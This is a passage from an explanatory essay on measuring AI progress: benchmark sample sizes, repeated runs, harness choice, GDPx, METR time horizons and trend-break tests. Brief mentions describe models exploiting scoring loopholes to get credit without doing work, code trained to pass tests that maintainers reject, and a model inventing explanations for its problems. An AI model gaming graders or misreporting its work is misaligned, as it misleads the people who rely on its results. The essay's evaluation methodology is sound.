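Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a simpler rule for when each task is run only once. On many benchmarks, the entire bracketed expression in Miller's formula is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. For a model that succeeds half the time, this equals 0.25. The table applies both approaches.

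| True difference | Tasks needed, Miller's example, one run | Tasks needed, Miller's example, five runs | Tasks needed, Wang's rule, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,400 | 560 | 790 |
| 10 points | 350 | 140 | 200 |
| 15 points | 155 | 62 | 87 |
| 20 points | 87 | 35 | 49 |

A suite of 60 tasks with one run each can therefore reliably detect only gains of at least roughly 18 to 24 points. If the true gain is 15 points, the test will often miss it, so a p-value above 0.05 is poor evidence that progress has stopped. A suite small enough for one person to build can't reliably detect the five-point differences that companies often advertise, unless the models perform very similarly on each task.

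On Miller's figures, running each of 60 tasks three times instead of once would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 24 points to 17. Ten runs would reduce it to 14, and even unlimited runs would leave it at 12. With a budget of 300 runs per model, running 300 different tasks once would detect smaller differences than running 60 tasks five times. But preparing a new task may take hours of work, while repeating one costs only money, so repeating tasks is usually the better choice for a small team.

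Wang's measurements suggest that repeated runs are more valuable than Miller's example implies. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, because similar models tend to find the same questions hard. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a difference of about 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing reduces this to eight points, and pairing with averaged runs reduces it to between two and four.

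Runs of the same task share its difficulty, so three runs of 60 tasks don't give 180 independent results. The tester should average each model's runs on each task and subtract one model's average from the other's, which leaves 60 differences. A computer can then randomly flip the signs of these differences thousands of times and count how often their average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. This gives a p-value without assuming that the differences follow a bell curve.

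The number of runs needed also depends on what the result is for. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement on their 500 tasks takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. These figures account only for random variation between runs, so they apply to someone who cares about those particular tasks. Wang objects to measuring noise this way because most people want to know how a model will do on other tasks of the same kind.

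Repeated runs also measure reliability. DeepSWE-preview, run in the harness its developers had used to train it, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% on all five.

Using very hard tasks doesn't remove the need for statistics. Nobody solves a famous open problem by guessing, but as Wang points out, a model will usually fail on problems that hard, and then we learn nothing from the suite. Once models solve some of the tasks, comparing their success rates requires the same statistics as any other comparison.

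### The same harness or the best one for each model

Bjarnason and colleagues also show how much a comparison between models can depend on the harness. In nano-agent, a minimal harness they wrote, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks, about twice DeepSWE-preview's 31.4%. In R2E-Gym, the harness used to train DeepSWE-preview, Devstral-2 solved 34.9% and DeepSWE-preview 34.4%.

If every model runs in the same harness, you won't mistake an improvement in the harness for an improvement in the model. But the score still depends partly on how well the model suits the harness. A minimal harness that no developer has used for training, like nano-agent, avoids giving one model an advantage, but it may lack a feature that a newer model needs to perform at its best.

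Running each model in its best harness shows what a user could achieve with it, which is the right comparison for someone choosing a tool. But it is a poor way to date a jump in the models, because harnesses improve too. The search for the best harness is another source of bias. A tester who is excited about a new model may spend a weekend adjusting its prompts but leave the old model's prompts unchanged. A fair rule would give both models the same amount of adjustment, using only practice tasks that aren't in the suite.

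To test whether models are improving faster than before, a small team should give priority to comparing them in the same frozen harness. It could then run both models in their developers' current harnesses on 20 of the 60 tasks, chosen at random. With 20 tasks, the team could detect only a very large difference, but that is enough to reveal a mismatch like Devstral-2's. If the new model leads by 15 points in the frozen harness but the old one is far ahead in the developers' harnesses, the team has good reason not to announce a jump.

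Luu also argues for testing with the best set-up because many benchmarks test models the way an inexperienced user would use them, giving a short instruction and accepting whatever comes back. A professional knows how agents tend to fail and works around it, for example by making an agent run code to confirm its explanation of a bug. A new model that no longer needs this help may help beginners a lot and experts very little. The suite's owner should decide which kind of user it represents and use the same instructions throughout.

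### A pelican and three quick benchmarks

Willison asks each model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. This is the smallest possible suite, with one public task and no written grading rule. It takes so little work that he can run it on every model within minutes of release, and readers can judge the drawings themselves. It could reveal a very large change, such as the first model to draw a recognisable bicycle, but one drawing per model can't show whether a better drawing came from a better model or a lucky attempt. Judging twenty drawings from each model, shuffled and unlabelled, would solve this, though the test would still measure only how well models draw pelicans on bicycles.

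In November 2025 Willison also used a new, more detailed version of the request, and Opus 4.5 did much better on it than on the original. He showed both drawings. If he had shown only the drawing from the detailed request beside an older model's attempt at the original, readers could easily have credited the model with an improvement that came from the prompt.

Luu instead used very few tasks and ran them many times. Colleagues had recommended "caveman mode", a set of instructions that makes an agent write tersely to save money. To test it, Luu had an agent create three benchmarks, spending about 15 seconds on the request for each. Two asked for a piece of code to run faster, and the third asked for a program that plays the card game Lost Cities. All three gave a continuous score, such as the speed-up achieved, which carries more information than a pass or fail.

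On the first optimisation task, GPT-5.5 cost 48% less with caveman mode than without it when each was run once. The average saving was 69% after two runs of each and 26% after 50. The average speed-up was 1.03 with caveman mode and 1.01 without. The first two estimates would have made a convincing post and correctly showed a saving, but they were far too high.

In Luu's data, the standard deviation of the speed-up across GPT-5.5's runs was 0.075, so 50 runs of each version can reliably detect a difference of about 0.04. Detecting a difference of 0.02 as reliably would take around 220 runs of each. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a similar design, with one task, a continuous score and 52 runs for every pairing of model and harness.

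Three tasks can't support a general ranking, however many times each is run. GPT-5.4 beat the newer GPT-5.5 on the first optimisation task but did much worse on the card game. Luu had seen people on Reddit call GPT-5.5 better, worse, cheaper and more expensive than its predecessor, and he could find support for each claim in the three benchmarks. When others publish a single overall score, he asks to see the distribution.

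Luu doubts that benchmarks help people choose a model, and says that the people whose judgment he trusts mostly go by impressions. A suite drawn from someone's own work partly answers this objection, since its tasks at least resemble the ones that person cares about. But if the real job involves days of guidance, a one-prompt version of it may favour the wrong model. In one case Luu describes, Opus did better than GPT at writing a game-playing program from a single prompt. When he guided each of them through a longer project to build a very strong player, GPT seemed to do better, because Opus kept inventing explanations for its problems.

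### GDPx

The research firm SemiAnalysis took a much more expensive approach with *GDPx*, launched at the start of November 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and software engineering, and fourteen specialist companies helped to make them. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect the most capable models to be worth paying for. They consider it a mistake to select work by its share of the economy, and they left out government, real estate and insurance, so a high score is weak evidence of ability at office work in general.

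The tasks are so hard that the best score at launch was 12.0%, by Claude Opus 5.5, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. This leaves plenty of room for later models to improve. But nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks, so at first those tasks couldn't distinguish good models from bad ones.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%. If each score came from one pass-or-fail attempt per task, the standard error of a difference between two models would be two to three points by Wang's rule. Differences of less than about five points could then easily be luck. The 9.7-point rise from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is much too large for that, and is strong evidence of a real improvement on these tasks.

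GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by only 2.9 points, and Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon are 0.8 points apart. Both gaps are too small to settle which model is better. Rankings within a single field are even less certain because the average field has only 19 tasks. At a success rate of 20%, the standard error of a difference is about nine points. Tasks from the same company may also resemble one another, which would increase the uncertainty in all these comparisons.

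Refusals also affect the scores, because some models have safety classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, which sometimes stop the models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as intended). Kan and colleagues therefore published a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They think either ranking could be called correct. The original ranking is better for customers, who can't use an ability that the company blocks, while the second is closer to a measure of the model's underlying ability. It would be best to publish both for every release, because otherwise a new model could seem smarter when the company had only relaxed a filter.

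GDPx scores also differed from opinion on social media. In late November, many posters were praising Gemini 4 Neon and complaining about GPT-6.2 Astra, but Neon scored only 10.1%, about half Astra's score. Kan and colleagues suggest that most of these people weren't giving the models hard enough problems, and were judging them by how pleasant they were to work with. They agree that OpenAI's latest models are very unpleasant to work with.

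The posters may still have been right about their own work. On tasks that both models can do, the more pleasant one may well be the better choice, and GDPx has few such tasks. Someone choosing between them could learn more by testing both on 60 of their own past jobs, as long as the difference is large enough to be detectable with 60 tasks.

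## Keeping scores comparable over the years

A task suite that separates this year's models well may be useless in two years. Models may solve nearly all of it, learn its answers from their training data, or get extra training on the kind of work it contains. The owner then has to replace some of the tasks and still be able to compare new models with old ones.

### How a suite wears out

Progress on a test can seem to stall well before the test saturates and can no longer separate the best models. If every release halves the share of tasks that a model fails, the scores might run 60%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%. The gains shrink from 20 points to 2.5, although each release makes the same relative improvement. On a suite of 60 tasks, the last gain is one or two tasks, which could easily be luck.

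The highest achievable score on a task suite is often below 100%, because some tasks are faulty. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision in which the organisation removed 15 of its 170 tasks and updated 53. The usual reasons were confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model get credit without doing the work. If 5% of a suite's tasks are impossible to pass as graded, a model that scores 95% cannot score any higher.

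Suppose contamination has given a new model the answers to ten of a suite's 100 tasks, four of which it would have solved anyway. Its score rises six points with no gain in ability. The problem tends to grow with time, because people discuss public tests online and later models train on the discussions. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) kept most of their tasks private for this reason when they introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The owner of a suite can also write a few fresh tasks each year and check whether new models do as well on them as on old tasks of similar difficulty.

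Developers can also raise a score without any leak, by training a model on thousands of tasks that resemble a popular test. The model gets better at such tasks, but its score becomes a less reliable guide to its other abilities. Tests that a computer can grade are especially susceptible to this, because reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) works best where success is easy to recognise. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which AI companies had deliberately tried to improve. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that models attempt without external tools, but it had too little early data there to rule it out.

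When models can solve nearly all the tasks in a suite, choosing new ones because the best current model fails them exaggerates the next model's gain, for the same reason that a collection of saved failures does. Kwa and colleagues point out that many benchmarks select tasks this way, which also biases their comparisons of models with people. Choosing new tasks by how long they take people avoids both problems.

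### Linking an old suite to a new one

A score of 27% on a hard new suite may represent more ability than 73% on an easy old one. To compare them, testers can run some models on both suites, or include some of the old tasks in the new suite. They can then put all the results on one scale with item-response theory, a set of methods that also makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. In its simplest form, known as the Rasch model, every model has an ability, every task has a difficulty, and only the gap between them matters:

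chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, 95% if it is three units higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

Suppose every task in the old suite has a difficulty of 0. Model A solves 73% of them, so its ability is 1, and model B solves 95%, so its ability is 3. The testers then write a harder suite, on which B solves 27%. B's ability must be one unit below the difficulty of the new tasks, so their difficulty is 4. A later model, C, solves 73% of the new tasks, so its ability must be 5.

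| | Old suite (difficulty 0) | New suite (difficulty 4) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 5% (predicted) | 1 |
| Model B | 95% | 27% | 3 |
| Model C | 99% (predicted) | 73% | 5 |

C is as far ahead of B as B was ahead of A, but the old suite would have shown a gain of 22 points for B and only four for C.

The link in this example is weak because it depends on one model that had nearly saturated the old suite. If that suite had 100 tasks, B could easily have scored anywhere from 91% to 99% by luck, which would put its estimated ability between 2.3 and 4.6. An error in that estimate shifts the estimates for the new tasks and every later model by the same amount. Owners should therefore add harder tasks early, while several models still score in the middle of the range on the old ones.

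Shared tasks have a different weakness. If their answers have leaked, new AI models will score too high on them and seem more capable than they are. The statistical model will then overestimate the difficulty of the new tasks that those AI models still fail.

### METR's time horizon, step by step

The Rasch scale has no natural unit, so an ability of 5 is hard to interpret. METR solves this by using the time people take to complete a task as its measure of difficulty.

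Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four files, take a person seconds. Fixing a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them. For the first version, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary average does. If three people take one, three and nine hours, the geometric mean is three hours, and the ordinary average is four hours and twenty minutes.

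According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers who test a model first choose a harness and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in the main suite. They look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, and people review the suspicious ones. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

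METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b × (log₂ task length − log₂ horizon)))

This is the item-response formula again, with the logarithm of the task's length in place of its difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon in place of the model's ability. The parameter b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when the task's length equals the horizon, so METR reads the horizon off the curve at 50%.

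Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of about 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would then solve 80% of 24-minute tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

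A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take about two hours for a skilled person who is new to the project. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an employee who knows the project may be much faster too. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to make some repairs to METR's own code. A two-hour task for a contractor might therefore take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

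### Revisions to the record

METR has changed the tasks, the software and the calculation since it published the first version.

| Date | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | First version, with 170 tasks | Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 |
| January 2026 | Version 1.1, with 228 tasks and new testing software | The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 |
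| 3 March 2026 | METR corrected a mistake in fitting the curve | Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12 |
| 8 May 2026 | METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview | METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable |
| 20 November 2026 | Much longer and more open-ended tasks | Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months |

Version 1.1 is a good example of how to replace an old suite, because METR published the old and new figures side by side. The estimated horizon rose from 94 minutes to 121 for OpenAI's o3, and from 138 to 214 for GPT-5. GPT-5's horizon was 1.5 times as long as o3's on the old scale and 1.8 times as long on the new one. Someone who compared o3's old figure with GPT-5's new one would have found a ratio of 2.3 and might have reported a jump in capability.

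METR also checked whether the new testing software had caused the changes. It tested five models on the old tasks in both the old and new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old software, but the overall effect was small. Most of the revision came from the change in tasks and from random variation between runs.

The new tasks made the trend steeper, because estimates for old models fell and those for recent models rose. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth in horizons over two years from about 21-fold to about 48-fold. The models were largely the same in both calculations. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

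The new doubling time lies within the old estimate's confidence interval, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the interval allows for drawing a completely new set of tasks and METR kept most of the old ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks and 1,707 runs that appear in both versions, so the second version isn't an independent replication of the first.

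By early 2026 the suite was close to saturation. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest.

The seriousness of this problem first became clear with Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's corrected horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, which covers over a year of progress at the recent pace. Cotra reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time and never solved the other five. With so few failures on the longest tasks, it is hard to estimate where the curve crosses 50%.

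In March, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The tasks and runs stayed the same, but the correction shortened the estimate for Opus 4.6 by about a sixth, to 12 hours. Anyone who had read the February figure as evidence of a jump had to allow for this reduction, although the new estimate was still more than double the one for Opus 4.5.

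*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned in April that the most famous chart in AI "might be obsolete soon". METR responded on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with a larger range of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A doubling time of 3.6 months means time horizons grow about tenfold a year.

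This is strong evidence that rapid growth has continued on much longer tasks, but weaker evidence that it has sped up, because the drop from 131 days (4.3 months) to 3.6 months is smaller than the change between versions when 1.1 was introduced, which came largely from replacing tasks.

For the update, METR also tested models on work that needs judgment, and the results were much weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR placed Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Grades this coarse can show improvement but can't be used to estimate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz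 expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### A flat stretch in the scale

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes the task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using version 1.1's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They estimated how hard each task was from which AIs solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to how long the task takes humans.

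The relationship was close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that can do 2-minute tasks needs only slightly more ability to do 30-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Suppose, to exaggerate a little, that 2-minute tasks have a difficulty of 1, 30-minute tasks 1.2 and one-hour tasks 2.2. If a new model raises ability from 1 to 1.2, the horizon grows 15-fold, from 2 minutes to 30. A later model that raises ability to 2.2 makes a gain five times as large but only doubles the horizon, so its improvement looks ordinary beside the earlier jump.

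Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of related tasks they had left out of the fit, and the curves predicted results better than METR's approach on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which mainly date from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest AIs, their curves and METR's almost coincide. Their reanalysis therefore casts more doubt on apparent jumps in 2023 and 2024 than on recent ones. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

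They also found that repeated runs of the same AI on the same task gave identical results in 83% of cases, whereas METR's fitted curve would imply about 60% if the runs were independent. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of six tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities estimated by their own model and found that they matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. The match supports using the chart to look for a break in the trend, but not to judge how long a task an AI model could do.

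The scale may not be regular above 30 hours, where the first suites had no tasks. If it has another flat stretch, say between one week and one month, a modest improvement could make the horizon jump from one to the other. The November update extends the scale toward longer tasks, so these checks matter more than before.

Estimates of how long tasks take people also contain errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's assumptions about these times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. The time horizons were less reliable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

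The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons because an error that changes every task's length by the same factor cancels out when one horizon is divided by another. But if the people METR hired for the long tasks were more skilled than those it hired for the short ones, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are and the trend less steep than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether this happened with the published data.

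### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single suite covers only some kinds of work and eventually saturates. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids depending on one by merging the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI treats each benchmark as if it were one large exam question, with a difficulty and a number for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−sharpness × (capability − difficulty)))

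No model needs to take every test. If an old model took tests 1 and 2, and a new model took tests 2 and 3, they can be compared through test 2. Overlaps like this can keep scores comparable for years as old benchmarks saturate and new ones appear.

Nguyen and Fithian note that this flexibility leaves the index without an everyday unit like an hour of work. Its zero and units are arbitrary, and GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to about 150 when Epoch AI changed the scale. A gain is therefore more useful expressed in months of the earlier trend than in points. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gain equals a little over four months of progress.

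Most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks, so there can be few models linking one benchmark to another. The scores also depend on which benchmarks are included. If most of the new ones test programming, scores will rise faster for a model that is unusually good at programming than for one that improved equally in every area.

Even a well-linked index may not show whether a model is good enough for an employer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. The index may still rank models correctly, since it measures how they compare with one another and doesn't mark the level that would satisfy an employer.

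### Tidy tasks and rejected code

Critics of METR's chart often object that its tasks are unlike real jobs. The tasks come with clear instructions, need little background knowledge and have answers that a computer can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the world's office workforce. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the measure, acknowledged that AI agents couldn't yet reliably do even fairly low-skilled work such as remote executive assistance.

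Kwa and colleagues looked for signs that this distorted the trend. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether a resource is limited. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the set. This suggests that models have a shorter horizon on real work, but that it grows about as fast. The evidence is limited because even the messier half consists of tasks that a computer can grade.

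Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from the Epoch index with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that the growth rate differs too, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

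Familiarity could explain a large part of the gap. If the companies count the hours their own experienced staff would need, adjusting for METR's finding that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long would reduce a 33-fold gap to roughly two- to sevenfold. But familiarity couldn't explain why the gap is growing. Progress may be faster on checkable tasks than on real ones, or employees may keep giving the agents harder work.

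Another objection is that code can pass its tests without being good enough to use. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the SWE-bench tests, either for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions. METR also says agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result.

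The share of passing code that maintainers reject, like bias in self-reports, distorts the trend only if it changes. Suppose the share of tasks passed rises from 60% to 80% between two releases, but the share of passing code that maintainers accept falls from 50% to 40%, perhaps because the developer trained the newer model to satisfy tests. Usable work would rise only from 30% to 32% of tasks. Testers could detect this by giving maintainers an unlabelled sample of passing code from each release.

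### Whether one unit always means the same amount

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics Nguyen and Fithian cite, made a more fundamental objection in August 2026. He argued that AI capability has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, the way a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as a rise from 20 to 30. We need such a scale to say that AI is speeding up, or that one release was a bigger advance than another.

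His most striking example is time horizons. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve. If capability were proportional to hours, that seven-hour step would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. Counting in doublings gives a more plausible answer, but it also turns steady exponential growth into a straight line, and the data don't show whether the exponential or the straight line is the true picture.

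The Epoch index's units come only from the formula that converts scores into capability. Another formula with a similar shape could fit the scores about as well and give different gaps between models. Lewis also questions the 2024 acceleration that appears in both METR's data and the index. Around then, both measures began to rely more on tests of long reasoning. If those tests separate models more sharply than older tests do, they would distort both measures in the same way, and both would show an acceleration even if capability grew steadily.

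Lewis is right that these scales can't measure how much "better" one AI is than another in general. Each additional unit on the Rasch scale multiplies a model's odds of success on every task by about 2.7. But as Lewis points out, the scale measures success on tests, which may not be proportional to the ability people care about.

Many useful questions don't need a scale with equal units. A company deciding whether to delegate a job needs to know the success rate on that job. We can also rank models on any reasonable scale, and Lewis accepts that we can often tell a large difference from a small one. But a claim that a release broke a trend does depend on the scale, because a series that bends on one scale can be straight on another. Such a claim, including any about the November 2025 releases, is worth testing only if someone named the scale and the trend line before seeing the result. "AI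 leapt ahead" would have to be restated as something like "Its horizon was twice what the trend in doublings predicted" before anyone could check it.

### OpenAI's success rate on its own research

Some records follow real work instead of a fixed suite. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed, without help, research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

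This series avoids several of the problems with suites. Employees chose the tasks because they wanted the work done, and new work keeps arriving, so the answers can't have leaked in advance. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models do worse on tasks from employees than on those in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check.

But OpenAI's staff didn't give the agents the same tasks in March and October. In the Rasch model, a rise from 23% to 46% could mean that ability went up by about one unit, or that ability stayed the same and the tasks became about one unit easier. The two-to-four-hour limit rules out some changes in difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that length doesn't always predict difficulty.

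The mix of work could change the success rate a great deal. In October the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If these were the only two kinds of task and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the work, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 47% without the agents improving at either.

The bias could just as well make the published gain too small. Researchers who see agents succeed at easy tasks may start giving them harder ones, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents improved. Models improved so quickly on fixed tests over the same months that easier work is very unlikely to explain the whole rise, but the series can't show how much of the rise it does explain.

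OpenAI could find out by saving the starting files for 100 randomly chosen March tasks and giving them to October's agents. An easier method is to calculate October's success rate for each kind of work, then average those rates, weighted by March's mix of tasks. In the two-task example, that average would be 30%, the same as before, so it would show no gain.

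## Testing the November 2025 reports against the trend

A release broke the trend if it did better than earlier releases led people to expect. Statisticians call the gap between a result and its prediction a residual, and measuring it takes four steps.

1. Choose a scale, a starting date and a type of curve.
2. Fit the curve to the releases that came before the one in question, leaving that one out.
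3. Extend the curve to the new release date, and calculate how far from it a result could fall by chance.
4. See whether the new result lies outside that range.

For a straight line fitted to n earlier releases, the standard error of the prediction is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − m)²/S)

Here s is the typical distance of the earlier releases from the line, t is the date of the new release, m is the average date of the earlier ones, and S is the sum of the squared differences between their dates and m. The prediction gets less certain the further ahead it reaches. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the prediction if there are many earlier releases, and more than three if there are only five.

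A residual of zero means that the release brought the usual amount of progress, which in 2025 was a lot.

### Opus 4.5 on METR's time horizon

On METR's first suite, GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had a time horizon of 138 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a time horizon of 289 minutes. The horizon had more than doubled in 109 days, which looks like a break in the trend METR had described, a doubling every seven months.

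A quick check is to multiply GPT-5's horizon by the growth expected over 109 days:

predicted horizon = GPT-5's horizon × 2^(109 / doubling time in days)

In January, METR (2026) published doubling times for three starting dates and both versions of its suite. The table shows the prediction for Opus 4.5 based on each doubling time.

| Trend since | First suite: doubling time | Prediction | Version 1.1: doubling time | Prediction |
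|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3h23 | 196 days | 5h14 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 3h38 | 131 days | 6h21 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 4h36 | 89 days | 8h22 |
| Measured | | 4h49 | | 5h20 |

(METR rounds 196 days to seven months. A literal seven months, about 213 days, would predict 3h17 on the first suite.)

Opus 4.5 beat all three predictions on the first suite, but on version 1.1 it barely beat the slowest trend and fell short of the other two. METR's estimate for GPT-5 had risen by 55% between the suites, and its estimate for Opus 4.5 by only 11%. The growth in horizon from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 therefore corresponds to a doubling time of 102 days on the first suite and 188 days on version 1.1.

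The measurements are also very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 1h50 to 21h08 on the first suite and from 2h50 to 12h09 on version 1.1, so every prediction in the table lies inside the interval for its suite. GPT-5's horizon is uncertain too. Some of the error cancels when we compare two models on the same tasks, but the measurements are still too rough to detect a break of ordinary size in the trend.

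The table also breaks the second rule of the test, because METR calculated those doubling times after it measured Opus 4.5, so the model's own score helped to set the lines. A stricter version uses only the five models that set records on the first suite earlier in 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes), o3 (94), Grok 4 (109), GPT-5 (138) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173). A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these horizons has a doubling time of 177 days and predicts 3h11 for Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1h42 to 5h58. The measured 4h49 is about 50% longer than predicted but within the interval.

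This result is also fragile. Without GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released only five days before Opus 4.5, the prediction rises to 3h49 and the excess shrinks from 51% to 26%.

Fowler credited GPT-5.2 along with Opus 4.5, though GPT-5.2 didn't come out until 11 December. METR later estimated its time horizon at about six and a half hours. Extending the 131-day doubling trend from GPT-5 gives just under seven hours, so GPT-5.2 doesn't look like a break from the trend either.

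### Choosing the line after seeing the result

Depending on the choice of trend and suite, someone can truthfully report that Opus 4.5 beat the prediction by 42% (the seven-month trend and the first suite) or fell short of it by 36% (the trend since 2024 and version 1.1).

There are sometimes good reasons to prefer one starting date. Nguyen and Fithian found that horizons between 2 and 30 minutes can grow with little gain in ability. The GPT-4 models of 2023 and early 2024 were in that range, so a trend that starts with them may overestimate the horizons of later models. The five records of 2025 are all above 30 minutes. The choice of date also matters much more than errors in METR's timings of people. ErnestScribbler found that these errors change the doubling time by less than 10%, which would move the 6h21 prediction by about half an hour.

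Whether a release looks like a jump also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. A series that bends gently upward will rise above any straight line fitted to its past, so one release after another will look like a jump. A curve that is too flexible can follow any jump and leave no residual.

Analysts are even more tempted to choose the date of the break after seeing the scores. Scores scatter around any trend, so somewhere in a long series several low ones will happen to precede several high ones. An analyst who picks out that place and tests it as if it were the only candidate will find too many breaks. The Quandt test guards against this, as does waiting for new data. Programmers had named November as the turning point by early January 2026, so the models released from February onward provide a fair test of whether the pace had changed.

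### Three measures that had already accelerated

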